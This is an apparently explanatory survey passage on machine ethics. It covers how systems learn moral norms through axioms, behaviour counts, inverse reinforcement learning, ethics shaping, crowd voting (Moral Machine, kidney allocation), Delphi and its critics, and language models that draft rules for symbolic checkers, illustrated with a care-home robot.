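| Moral cases involving the duty to help, judged correctly | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Reversed conventions learned | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The axioms blocked nearly all the bad moral teaching but still let the system learn conventions. The only convention it rejected was talking back to a teacher, which it classified as harm.

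The duty to help failed because, although "harming is forbidden" rules out every specific way of harming, "helping is obligatory" does not make any specific way of helping obligatory. The system therefore had no grounds for rejecting a teacher's instruction not to help an injured person. Olson and Forbus suggest writing more specific duties, but that would bring back the long lists of rules that learning was supposed to avoid.

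The perfect score on prohibitions deserves some caution. The version without axioms was bound to fail every moral case because it accepted what its teachers told it, and they were always wrong. The test therefore mainly showed whether the system's background knowledge connected each of the 27 bad actions to an axiom. The researchers also chose the labels that fitted their axioms when the original studies disagreed about whether an action was moral or conventional.

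The thesis repeats the experiment with the revised method of combining evidence and with seven axioms, which now include prohibitions on lying and on breaking agreements. The scores in the table stayed the same. In the normal world, the system learned all 109 norms correctly, with or without axioms. This was a weak test of its ability to weigh evidence, however, because Olson set the reliability of each statement at 0.9. A single statement then produces an average of 0.95, so the system accepted each norm as soon as one teacher had stated it.

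### Who writes the axioms

In both experiments, the researchers wrote the axioms. Olson defends this choice with an argument about luck, using the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's example of Gullible Joe, who believes his friends when they tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese. Even if the moon were made of cheese, Joe would not know it, because he would have believed his friends anyway. Olson argues that a machine that learns norms only from people is in Joe's position, because it would have learned the opposite norms with equal confidence if its teachers had reversed their verdicts.

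The argument assumes that some norms are true whatever anyone believes. Someone who thinks that a society's norms are right for that society could reply that the machine has learned all there is to know. Most people would probably agree with Olson about the Inverted World, but they might disagree about which norms are true everywhere.

Another objection is that the machine's axioms also come from people, namely its programmers. Olson replies that the axioms are few and very abstract, so they depend less on one society's outlook. He admits that this may not defeat the objection. The thesis lists bias in the axioms among its unsolved problems, along with the system's inability to question them.

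Abstract axioms also leave much of the moral judgment to the background knowledge. For the thesis experiment, Olson added 120 facts and 20 rules to the knowledge base. One rule classifies banishing someone because of a disability as discriminatory. Nearly everyone would agree with that, but people would disagree about many such rules for a care home. For example, they might disagree about whether locking the front door hinders the freedom of a resident with dementia, or whether leaving it unlocked exposes her to harm.

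The system can't answer that question because it doesn't rank its axioms. Olson discusses a similar problem with surgeons, who must cut a patient to help him and would therefore break the axiom against harm. He suggests that the axioms might provide reasons for and against an action, while a person makes the final judgment. The axioms would then work more like prima facie duties, and a designer would again need some way to rank them, such as judged cases or precedents.

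### Learning from how often people do something

The simplest way to learn from behaviour is to count. For each context, the program divides the number of times people did something by the number of times they could have done it. If staff knocked before 96 of 100 bedroom entries but only 3 of 100 dining room entries, the robot can learn that people knock at bedrooms in particular.

The robot cannot learn from this whether knocking is a norm or a habit. Staff may also take the same corridor to the kitchen 96 times out of 100 because it is the shortest, and nobody would mind if the robot took another. Other people's reactions help distinguish a norm from a habit. If someone who walks in without knocking gets a sharp look or apologises, there is probably an injunctive norm. Olson notes that some researchers who study groups of interacting programs have worked on learning norms from outward responses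 such as praise. These responses are imperfect evidence, since people sometimes praise things they privately dislike.

Counts also depend on the surroundings. Olson cites an experiment in which people littered more in a place that was already littered. A robot that learned from such places could conclude that littering is normal. If it then littered too, it would add to the litter that the next person or robot learns from. Designers should at least exclude the robot's own actions from its counts.

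### Inferring what people are trying to achieve

Counting does not help much in a situation nobody has been in before, where the robot needs some idea of why people act as they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward and a program learns behaviour that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and estimates the reward they seem to be pursuing.

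A common version assumes that people usually choose the action with the higher reward but sometimes choose another:

`P(action) = exp(R(action)) / sum of exp(R) over all available actions`

*R* is the reward for an action in the current situation. With only two actions, the difference between their rewards is the natural logarithm of the ratio of how often the person chooses each.

Suppose the robot watches a nurse who, when a resident refuses medicine, can remind him again or leave him alone. The designers assume that a second reminder adds *h* to the reward for each level of harm it prevents and subtracts *a* because it intrudes on the resident. When the harm is at level 1, she reminds in 50 of 100 cases, so the two actions must have equal rewards and *h* − *a* = 0. At level 2, she reminds in 88 of 100 cases, so 2*h* − *a* = ln(88/12), or about 2. Both *h* and *a* are therefore about 2.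 At level 3, which the robot has never seen, the reward for reminding is about 4 higher than for leaving him alone, and the formula predicts that she would remind in 98% of cases.

That is a useful prediction from very little information, but it depends on whether the designers chose the right features. If the nurse reminds people because a missed dose means paperwork, and serious cases need more of it, her choices would look the same, and the robot would credit her with a concern for harm that she may not have. It might then be wrong about cases where a missed dose is dangerous but needs no paperwork. Likewise, if she often leaves residents alone because the ward is short of staff, the robot will underestimate how much she cares about harm.

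The method also requires information about what the nurse believed her actions would do. If she wrongly thinks a drug is harmless, her failure to remind anyone reflects her factual error, but the robot may interpret it as indifference to harm. Because this version adds up weighted features, it also cannot express a priority that no weighted sum fits. Anderson and colleagues used logical clauses in MedEthEx because of this difficulty.

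### Rewarding human-like conduct

Wu and Lin avoid the question of why people act as they do. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), they let designers specify the reward for a task as usual, then add penalties and rewards that push the agent towards human conduct. They call this ethics shaping. The method first combines data from many people into a human policy, which gives the probability that a person would take each action in a given situation. It then compares this with the agent's own policy by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

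`D = sum over actions of P_agent(action) × ln(P_agent(action) / P_human(action))`

*D* is zero when the two policies are the same. Suppose a resident is dozing in the lounge and the robot earns a reward for vacuuming. At present it vacuums in 80% of such situations and waits in 20%, while staff vacuum in 10% and wait in 90%. The divergence is:

`D = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36`

If the robot vacuumed in only 20% of these situations, *D* would fall to about 0.04. In a simplified version of the method, the robot's score is its average reward for the task minus half of *D*. If a clean lounge is worth 1, vacuuming 80% of the time scores 0.12 and vacuuming 20% of the time scores 0.18, so the robot does better by letting the resident sleep. But if a clean lounge is worth 10, the scores are about 7.3 and 2.0, and the robot vacuums. The designer has to choose the weight of the penalty,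 which amounts to deciding how to weigh a resident's nap against a clean lounge.

Wu and Lin argue that their method avoids shortcomings that other researchers had found in inverse reinforcement learning. It is simpler, since it works with many existing learning algorithms and nobody has to guess which features people care about. However, it penalises unusual behaviour whether or not it is wrong. For example, nurses don't stand beside a bed all night, so a robot that did this to watch over a sick resident would get a large penalty, even though her family might be grateful.

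Robotics researchers still use divergence from human behaviour to control what a robot learns. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) limits this divergence in every situation instead of penalising it. Under the paper's assumptions, this also limits how far the robot's average movement can be from that of the human reference policy. The work is not about ethics, but such a limit would solve the problem of the valuable clean lounge, because the robot could not exceed it however large the reward for the task. It would also keep the robot close to bad human behaviour, which is a practical concern even in robotics, since the interventions the robot learns from are imperfect.

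### Learning from stories about good and bad conduct

Records of behaviour usually lack clear examples of what not to do, but children's stories often provide them. *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip in the American magazine *Highlights*, shows two boys in similar situations, with Goofus behaving badly and Gallant behaving well. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2020), Nahian, Frazier, Riedl and Harrison used the strip to train programs that classify descriptions of behaviour as normative or non-normative. They also tested the programs on two unrelated collections of text, with little or no further training. In later work, they used such a classifier to give game-playing agents a reward for acceptable behaviour in addition to the reward for the task.

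The strip is useful because every example is already labelled right or wrong, since readers know which boy to imitate. The programs must not see the names, or they could label the examples just by learning that Goofus is always wrong. The contrast between the boys also makes it clearer which part of the behaviour matters, because their situations are otherwise similar.

The norms are injunctive, but they are those of the writers and editors of an American children's magazine. They cover sharing and good manners well. They are unlikely to help when a competent adult refuses her medicine, because Gallant might choose either of the nurse's options.

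### Common behaviour may be wrong

All methods that learn from conduct face the objection that common behaviour is not necessarily right. If most staff discuss residents in the lift, they still violate the residents' privacy. Trained on this behaviour, ethics shaping would penalise a robot for keeping quiet. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer that staff put little value on privacy, which may be true of the staff but a poor guide to how the robot should behave.

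One reply is that most of what people do is decent, whatever their goals. Ethics shaping relies on this assumption, which seems reasonable in many everyday situations. A robot that imitates ordinary staff will probably treat residents better than one designed only to keep the floors clean. The assumption is weakest where many people share a bad habit.

Common practice can be a good reason in itself to follow a convention. If everyone in the building keeps to the left in corridors, the robot should too, because doing otherwise would get in people's way. So it matters that Olson and Forbus's system could still learn the conventions of the Inverted World. But the system has to recognise which norms are conventions, and it treats as a convention any norm that its axioms don't contradict.

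Designers can also choose whom the robot watches, for example by recording only nurses whom residents and colleagues regard as excellent. This removes some bad habits, but someone has to judge who is excellent, and even excellent nurses take shortcuts when the ward is busy.

Finally, designers can check learned norms against fixed axioms, as Olson and Forbus did with norms learned from instructions. The same axioms could in principle block norms learned from behaviour. They would work best against harmful actions, such as handling a resident roughly, since they correctly blocked all 27 prohibited acts in the Inverted World. But many bad habits in a care home are omissions. If staff usually ignore the call bell during the change of shift, a robot may learn to ignore it too. The axiom that requires helping others might not prevent this, since it failed in six of its seven cases.

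## Training models on the public's moral judgments

People often do things they disapprove of, so a robot that learns only by watching them will pick up some of that behavior. Researchers can avoid this by asking people to judge cases. MedEthEx learned its principle from verdicts on four cases, and GenEth learned its driving principle from six. With a website or paid online workers, researchers can collect millions of verdicts from the public.

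A large collection of public moral judgments can include situations that no small group of experts would have thought of. It also reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If nine people each have a 70% chance of judging a case correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But people also share mistakes. If most of them wrongly believe that an old sleeping tablet is safe to stop suddenly, asking nine thousand people will still produce the wrong verdict. The calculation also assumes that each case has a correct verdict.

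The public usually provides less information about each case than an expert does. GenEth's ethicist named the relevant features and their degrees, and a nurse who sets a precedent gives her reason. In most of the large studies, people only choose between two options or label a sentence, and a program has to estimate which considerations led to their answers.

### The Moral Machine and learning by voting

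The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each session has 13 dilemmas, each with two possible outcomes, such as killing a group of pedestrians or killing the passengers. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the site had collected nearly 40 million data points by the time its creators published their experiment.

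The creators built the site to study how people judge such cases. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used its data to automate the decisions. They had about 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million visitors, whom they call voters.

Their program describes each outcome with 23 numbers. These record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 types of character (such as a female doctor or a dog), and how many there are in total. Each voter has a list of 23 weights, *β*. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the voter's score for that outcome. The model assumes that voters usually choose the outcome with the higher score but sometimes choose the other:

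`P(voter chooses x over z) = Φ(score of x − score of z)`

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 50% when the scores are equal, about 84% when *x*'s score is higher by 1, and about 98% when it is higher by 2. For each voter, the program finds the weights that make that person's answers most probable. It then averages all the voters' weights in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models. In a new dilemma, the car uses the average weights to calculate each option's score and chooses the option with the highest.

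The researchers intend this as a last resort, for when the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. They also proved that under this model, the option with the highest score is an acceptable winner by most common voting rules, so designers do not have to choose between the rules. But the proof applies to the preferences that the average weights represent, and these preferences may differ from the voters' own.

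### A vote with three voters

Suppose three people judge whether the care robot should alert a nurse when a resident refuses her medicine. The model has two features, preventing harm and respecting the resident's choice. In this case, an alert scores 1 on preventing harm and 0 on respect, and leaving her alone scores 0 and 1. The program has estimated these weights:

| Voter | Weight on preventing harm | Weight on respecting choice | Chance of choosing the alert |
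|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 1.5 | 0.5 | 84% |
| Tom | 1.2 | 0.6 | 73% |
| Joan | 0.4 | 1.4 | 16% |
| **Average** | 1.03 | 0.83 | 58% |

The alert wins by 1.03 to 0.83, so Joan is outvoted. She will also be outvoted in every later case with the same trade-off, because the robot always uses the same average weights.

Averaging does not always favour the majority, though. Suppose Joan chooses the side that respects choice more consistently, so that her weight on respect is 2.4. The average weight on respect rises to 1.17, and the robot now leaves the resident alone. Priya and Tom still prefer the alert, and if all three voted according to their models, the alert would get 53% of the vote on average. Joan has more influence because the model gives larger weights to people whose answers are easier to predict, so a voter who follows one rigid rule can count for more than one who hesitates over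 hard cases.

To check how often this kind of discrepancy occurs, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the choice made with the average weights to the result of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of test cases with two options and in 95.1% of cases with ten. Replacing the 1.3 million models with one therefore changes few decisions. The researchers could not test whether the individual models represent the voters correctly, because they did not know how the actual voters would have decided the test cases.

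The individual models may be unreliable because each voter made only about 14 choices. With 14 answers and 23 weights, many different sets of weights usually fit one person's answers perfectly. In a simulation with 10 features and 20 voters, the program picked the right winner in 84.3% of cases with 30 choices per voter and 92.4% with 100. The researchers expect much of the error to cancel out across voters. They also mention an application to food donations, where the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

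### How averaging treats a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raises the question of whether such a system is fair to people with unusual views. Suppose a third of the voters share one set of weights and the rest share another, both groups are equally consistent, and the cases vary evenly in every direction. By our own calculation, the minority gets its way in a smaller share of the disputed cases the more its views differ from the majority's: about 30% if the groups disagree about half of all cases, but only about 16% if they disagree about five in six.

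A system could instead pick one voter at random for each case. The minority's view would then decide a third of disputes, but the robot might treat two identical refusals differently.

The designers also affect the result by choosing the features. The Moral Machine's features include gender and profession, and Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether these should influence who lives and dies. A designer could remove gender before the program makes any decisions, but this would overrule the voters on moral grounds. The features also leave out how likely each person is to die, which most people would probably want to know.

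### Asking the public who should get a kidney

Kidney allocation is a more realistic subject for such studies, since there are fewer donor kidneys than patients, and algorithms already influence who receives one. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman and colleagues created eight fictional patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption and general health. They asked 289 online workers to imagine having one kidney to allocate, and to choose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs. The program then gave each type of patient a weight, based on this formula:

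`P(A chosen over B) = weight of A / (weight of A + weight of B)`

The exchange algorithm first finds the plans that give kidneys to the most patients. Among these, it chooses the plan whose patients have the highest total weight. Favoring a popular patient type therefore never reduces the number of transplants.

Noothigattu and colleagues object to using the weights in this way because the weights mainly measure how much people agree, not how much more valuable they consider one transplant than another. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the young patient gets nine times the weight, whether or not people consider that transplant nine times as valuable. If 99% of people would choose the patient who drinks slightly less when everything else is equal, the ratio would be 99 to 1, even if all of them thought the difference hardly mattered.

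The survey also forced people to choose, which makes an even split between two patients ambiguous. Participants may have strong and opposite views, or they may consider the patients equal and pick at random. A robot or hospital should respond differently to these situations, because the first is a moral disagreement and in the second either choice is acceptable. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) addresses this by studying when people decline to choose between two patients who differ in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. An option to decline is very easy to add to a survey, and the answers could be used to teach a machine when to abstain.

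### Whether people's preferences are stable and simple

Most surveys ask each person a question only once, which assumes that their answer would not change over time. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested this by having participants choose between pairs of kidney patients in ten sessions, with some pairs repeated. Participants sometimes answered the same question differently. The researchers warn that an AI tool based on such answers may make decisions that conflict with people's values.

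Instability also limits how accurate a model can be. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a difficult question 90% of the time. Even a perfect model of her usual view will be wrong about one answer in ten. If a program learns her answer from one session and a researcher tests it against her answer from another, the two answers will match only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If the voters in the food donation study were about this consistent, the models' accuracy of about 90% may be close to the best possible.

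Repeating questions shows which answers are unstable, but not why. People may have been careless, or they may have thought about the question and changed their minds. If they changed their minds, the later answer is better evidence of what they believe, and averaging the two answers would be a mistake.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) used interviews to investigate how people reach their answers. Participants said which features should and should not count, then explained which patient they chose from each of three pairs. They differed in how they weighted the features and how they combined them. Some used rules of thumb to simplify the decision, and some changed their minds.

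A weighted sum can imitate some rules of thumb. For example, if a person always chooses the younger patient and considers dependents only when the ages are the same, a large enough weight on age will reproduce their choices. But if someone counts drinking against a patient only when it contributed to the kidney disease, no single weight on drinking can represent that view, and a program that fits one will represent the person as moderately opposed to drinkers in general. The designers would need to add a feature for the cause of the disease, and they would only know to do so if they had asked the person for their reasons.

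### Extracting readable rules from public verdicts

A list of 23 average weights is also hard for the public to discuss. Edmond Awad, one of the Moral Machine's creators, worked on an alternative with Beishui Liao and the creators of GenEth, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson. Their paper, *An Approach for Combining Ethical Principles with Public Opinion to Guide Public Policy* (2020), proposes writing short scenarios that each represent a choice between values, and collecting the public's verdicts on them. Machine learning then extracts principles from these verdicts, and the principles can serve both as a brief statement of policy and as rules for a machine.

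For the care robot, researchers could write six scenarios in which a resident refuses her medicine and ask the public whether the robot should alert a nurse. The table shows invented figures for how many people say yes.

| Harm from missing the dose | Resident is competent | Resident is confused |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 6% | 30% |
| Moderate | 45% | 80% |
| Severe | 76% | 96% |

A program could learn from the majority verdicts to alert the nurse if the harm is severe, or if it is moderate and the resident is confused. Residents and their families can read this rule and argue about it before anyone installs it. For instance, they might object that it lets the robot override a competent adult when the harm is severe, which would be hard to see from a list of average weights.

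The method depends on well-chosen scenarios. Six are enough for this table, but ten features with two values each would require 1,024. The rule also doesn't show how divided people were. An ILP program needs one verdict per case, so it would treat a case where 45% wanted an alert (a competent resident at moderate risk) the same as one where 6% did (slight harm). The designers could keep the percentages and have the robot pass cases near 50% to a nurse.

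### How Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgments

In all these studies, the designers had to describe each case with a fixed list of features. Delphi, a language model, accepts ordinary English instead. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it to predict people's moral judgments of everyday situations. The public sent more than four million queries to its online demonstration.

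The training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines judgments from existing collections. The researchers used templates to convert them into questions and answers. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of the research, list these sources:

| Source | Content | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Social-Chem-101 | Rules of thumb about everyday situations, each with an action and a judgment | 1.5 million |
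| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts with labels for offensiveness and bias | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Situations with a clear verdict | 21,000 |

The collection is less varied than it appears in the table. Moral Stories builds on Social-Chem-101, so about 97% of the judgments go back to that one dataset. Many of the situations in Social-Chem-101 come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The people who judged them were mostly educated, white and American.

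Delphi started as UNICORN, an 11-billion-parameter version of the general language model T5 with extra training in answering common-sense questions. Starting from this model helps because moral judgments often depend on facts. For example, to judge whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, the model needs information about electricity. The final stage of training adjusted the model to make the Norm Bank's answers more probable.

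Delphi can respond to small changes in context. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. With only 0.1% of the training examples, or about 1,700, its accuracy was 86.9%, and the full set raised this to 93.2%. A training set that included phrases with context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", produced better results than a set seven times larger that had only simple phrases, such as "speaking". A care home that wants to collect verdicts from the public should probably spend its money on detailed cases.

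### Delphi's accuracy and its failures

Delphi's answers matched people's judgments 92.8% of the time on a sample of 1,000 judgments that were not in its training data. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when its instructions included some examples. In the 2025 article, GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples.

The gap between Delphi and GPT-4 is hard to interpret because Delphi had learned from over a million judgments by similar people in the same format, while GPT-4 was tested without any examples. GPT-3 gained more than 22 points from a few examples, so GPT-4 would probably have gained some too. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since AI companies have released several generations of stronger models.

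Delphi also made some serious errors despite its high average score. *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, a Carnegie Council article, reports that Delphi accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children and called the spending wasteful only at $15 billion. The article also reports that visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from the demonstration. Its operators added a disclaimer within days, and later a form that users had to accept before asking anything.

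Jiang and colleagues measured bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups and asking Delphi about each combination. Delphi's answers denied the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. The rate fell to 0.2% when the researchers added "should" to each statement, as in "poor people should have the right to own property". One explanation is that, without "should", the statement can also be read as a factual claim about how poor people are treated. If so, Delphi's answers mixed up factual and normative knowledge.

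Other rewordings should make no difference. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments by Albrecht and colleagues in which simple changes of wording reversed language models' verdicts, although the moral content stayed the same. With such sensitivity, a care robot's decision to call a nurse could depend on how another part of its software phrases the refusal.

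The journal version includes two attempts to improve Delphi. For Delphi+, the researchers collected new public judgments on questions that the demonstration had answered badly. The error rate for human rights fell from 1.3% to 0.7% with the first wording and from 0.2% to 0.1% with the second. Delphi-Hybrid combines the model with explicit rules. It paraphrases a situation, splits it into parts and has Delphi judge each one. It also applies ten moral principles, such as the rule against killing, then looks for contradictions and keeps the judgments that fit together best. For "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", for example, the system can discard a favourable judgment of "achieve a greater good" because it conflicts with most of the others. People can inspect each step, which is impossible with Delphi alone, but the researchers had to choose the principles.

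### Newer models

Kilov and colleagues argue that predicting verdicts is the wrong test of moral competence. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes. The researchers therefore asked six language models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to identify the relevant features of a situation, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and point out any missing information.

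In the first experiment, 590 people compared the models' answers about 12 published scenarios with answers from members of the public. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and several did better. GPT-4o did best at identifying features, where by our calculation people preferred its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. The human answers were better than typical, because the researchers had selected the best of four to six for each scenario.

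However, the published scenarios contain few morally irrelevant details, and the models may have seen them in training. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new scenarios and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several models were now significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features. The second experiment is closer to a care robot's situation, because the robot has to notice that a resident is confused from a record that also includes irrelevant details, such as the television and the weather. The experiments cannot show whether the latest models still have this weakness.

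### Describing judgments and giving verdicts

Talat, Blix and colleagues criticised Delphi in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), published a month after the system's release. They developed their argument in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), which concludes that higher accuracy would not make such a system safe.

One criticism of Delphi is that its verdicts come without context or reasons, so different kinds of judgment get mixed together. It says "It's bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is health advice. It also advises against coffee for Mormons, whose reason is religious, and for pregnant women, whose reason is medical. Someone who learned these answers without the reasons would not know whether either group could drink decaffeinated coffee.

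Delphi's creators called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it represents what people think is right. Talat and colleagues' main objection is that giving a verdict on any new situation is prescriptive, because it amounts to telling people what they ought to do. The difference matters most when people disagree. If 60% of people approve of something and 40% do not, a single verdict has to leave out one side, while a description can include both.

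They also reject the idea that a crowd's average reveals the right answer. In a famous contest, the average of many people's guesses came very close to the weight of an ox, but there is no similar measurement to check moral judgments against. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe share. A model that learned from those people could reproduce the prejudice as a moral verdict.

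In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi predicts moral judgments and does not prescribe a moral truth. They published the Norm Bank as a record of what particular people think, without endorsing those views. They also argue that learning from many people reduces the influence of the researchers' own values, although they admit that it can't eliminate that influence. They agree that public judgments are not enough to deal with shared prejudices. They follow the philosopher John Rawls, who first proposed finding patterns in people's moral judgments and later argued that principles of justice should correct those patterns. They intend Delphi only to find the patterns.

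The distinction between predicting and prescribing is convincing when a researcher uses Delphi to study opinions, but less so when another program acts on its answers. The journal version describes systems that used Delphi to steer game-playing agents away from harmful actions and to choose sentences for stories. In such systems a predicted judgment works as an instruction, even if Delphi's creators call it a prediction. A designer could reduce the problem by having the model estimate how divided people are, so that the system can abstain in disputed cases.

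Talat and colleagues would probably not be satisfied with this, because they think ethical views develop through debate. The abolition of slavery required people to challenge what most of their contemporaries accepted. A model trained on the judgments of one period preserves them, and those who disagree have nobody to argue with. Retraining the model every year would only make it follow changes that people had already brought about elsewhere.

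It is also unclear who is responsible for a verdict. If a nurse leaves a resident alone and the resident comes to harm, the resident's family can ask the nurse to explain. If a robot left the resident alone because of a model like Delphi, the decision would come from thousands of online workers who had never heard of the resident and did not know how anyone would use their answers. The care home could take responsibility, but it would then need its own reasons for accepting the model's verdicts.

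Talat and colleagues suggest building safety into machines directly instead. A seat belt protects people without any representation of ethics, and AI systems could assist people while leaving moral decisions to them. Jiang and colleagues respond that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, and that regulation and human supervision cannot catch all of them. If a nurse is available, the care robot can refer every refusal to her, though this means reporting every resident who says no. If nobody is available, such as at night, the robot has to choose a response itself, and people disagree about the options, including doing nothing.

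## Extracting rules and facts from text with language models

Delphi gives a verdict on a refusal without stating the facts or rules behind it, so a care home cannot check them before the robot acts. A general language model can write those facts and rules down. Developers train such models to predict the next word in huge collections of text, which include drug leaflets, nursing textbooks, court rulings and arguments about ethics. The training text therefore already contains much of the knowledge the robot needs, often with reasons, and a designer can ask the model for it without interviewing anyone.

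A language model's answers can be wrong, and they may contradict one another. Several research groups therefore use the model only to draft facts and candidate rules from a description of a situation. A symbolic reasoner then derives a verdict and reports contradictions and gaps, and a person approves the rules.

### One refusal, from a note to a verdict

Suppose a staff member leaves this note for the care robot: "Mr Osei has refused his two o'clock tablet for Parkinson's disease because he wants to watch the football. He is competent to decide. He had soup for lunch and coughed a lot while eating it."

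The model reduces the note to two facts: Mr Osei refused a prescribed medicine, and he is competent. It also proposes two rules:

1. If a resident refuses a prescribed medicine, alert the nurse.
2. If a competent resident refuses a prescribed medicine, do not alert the nurse.

Each rule sounds reasonable on its own. The reasoner applies both and derives that the robot must alert the nurse and must not alert her. It returns this contradiction to the model, along with the two rules that produced it, and the model revises them:

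1. If a resident refuses a prescribed medicine and missing it could cause serious harm, alert the nurse.
2. If a competent resident refuses a prescribed medicine and missing it could not cause serious harm, do not alert the nurse.

The rules can no longer conflict, but neither applies to Mr Osei yet, because the facts don't include how harmful a missed dose would be. The reasoner reports this gap, and the model adds the fact that a late dose causes only slight discomfort. The reasoner then derives that the robot should not alert the nurse.

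The model can also search for gaps that this case does not reveal. The revised rules cover three of the four combinations of competence and serious harm. They do not cover a confused resident who refuses a vitamin pill, so the model can propose a third rule and a nurse can decide whether to accept it.

The verdict about Mr Osei is still wrong. Timing matters a great deal with Parkinson's medicines, and after a late dose some people cannot move or swallow properly. The model also left out the coughing, which may mean he already has trouble swallowing. But the derivation is valid and the rules are consistent, so the reasoner detects no error. It could have caught the false fact only if it already had a conflicting one, for example from a drug database that lists the tablet as time-critical.

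The nurse who approves the rules may not notice the error either. She reads them once, before the home starts using the robot, and both rules are sensible. The model supplies the fact about the tablet later, when Mr Osei refuses to take it. The designers should therefore get such facts from a checked source or have a person approve them too.

### Systems that check a model's draft

In *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) built an early version of this loop with GPT-3.5. Given a statement such as "I crushed the frog", the model identifies the moral principle the action violates and lists supporting facts. It then translates these into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a solver tries to prove a violation from them. If the proof fails, or proves a different violation from the one the model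 identified, the system keeps the facts the proof used and prompts the model for the missing ones.

The researchers tested the system, called Logic-Explainer, on 166 easier and 145 harder statements from ETHICS, one of Delphi's sources. After three rounds of corrections, 65.1% of its explanations for the easier statements and 55.2% for the harder ones were logically valid. When GPT-3.5 simply reasoned step by step, the figures were 22.9% and 10.3%.

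An explanation counts as valid here if the solver proved the violation that the model named, even if the model named the wrong one. Over the loop's three rounds, the share of valid explanations rose by about 24 percentage points on both sets. Accuracy at identifying the violations that human annotators chose rose much less, from 0.545 to 0.576 on one set and from 0.541 to 0.591 on the other.

The solver can also introduce errors because it treats two terms as equivalent if their meanings are similar enough. This is meant to stop small differences in wording from breaking a proof. In the frog example, crushing is a compression, a compression is a pushing force, and "pushing force" scores 0.823 for similarity to "physical harm", above the threshold of 0.5. A proof of the same form could classify a massage as physical harm.

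*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025), a more recent prototype, gives the user control over the rules. The user describes a planning problem and chooses principles such as beneficence or privacy. A language model drafts rules for that problem and gives a reason for each. The user can edit, delete or add rules, and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The model then translates the rules into code that assigns costs to actions, and a standard planner produces a plan, which the user sees next to one made without the rules. The built-in examples include elderly care.

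A person therefore still sets the priorities. Attaching costs to actions also resembles the weighted sum that Anderson and colleagues rejected for MedEthEx, since several slight violations can together outweigh a serious one.

In a test of the method with a version of DeepSeek-R1, the generated rules scored 0.82 for similarity, and the model produced usable code in 82.2% of attempts. The similarity score is a weak substitute for an expert's opinion because it depends largely on topic and wording, so "Alert the nurse if he refuses" and "Do not alert the nurse if he refuses" can score as very similar. The researchers call the results unexceptional and acknowledge that users currently need to know a planning language, which few nurses do.

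Some systems rely even more on the model. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) presents a proof of concept for driving in which GPT-4o Mini receives a goal and proposes conditions that would achieve it. The model merges overlapping conditions, evaluates each one, and works out which combinations are necessary and sufficient. A fixed set of legal and safety regulations limits what it may propose. But the same model performs all these steps, so a mistake about braking distances could go uncorrected.

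A separate solver would not necessarily help. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model extracts moral dilemmas from text and writes each one as a premise and two duties for the solver Z3, which can then prove that nobody could fulfil both duties. However, the model's instructions are to make the duties mutually exclusive when possible. A model that applied this instruction too broadly might describe Mr Osei's case as a choice between giving him his tablet on time and letting him watch the football. Z3 would confirm the conflict, even though he could take the tablet while watching.

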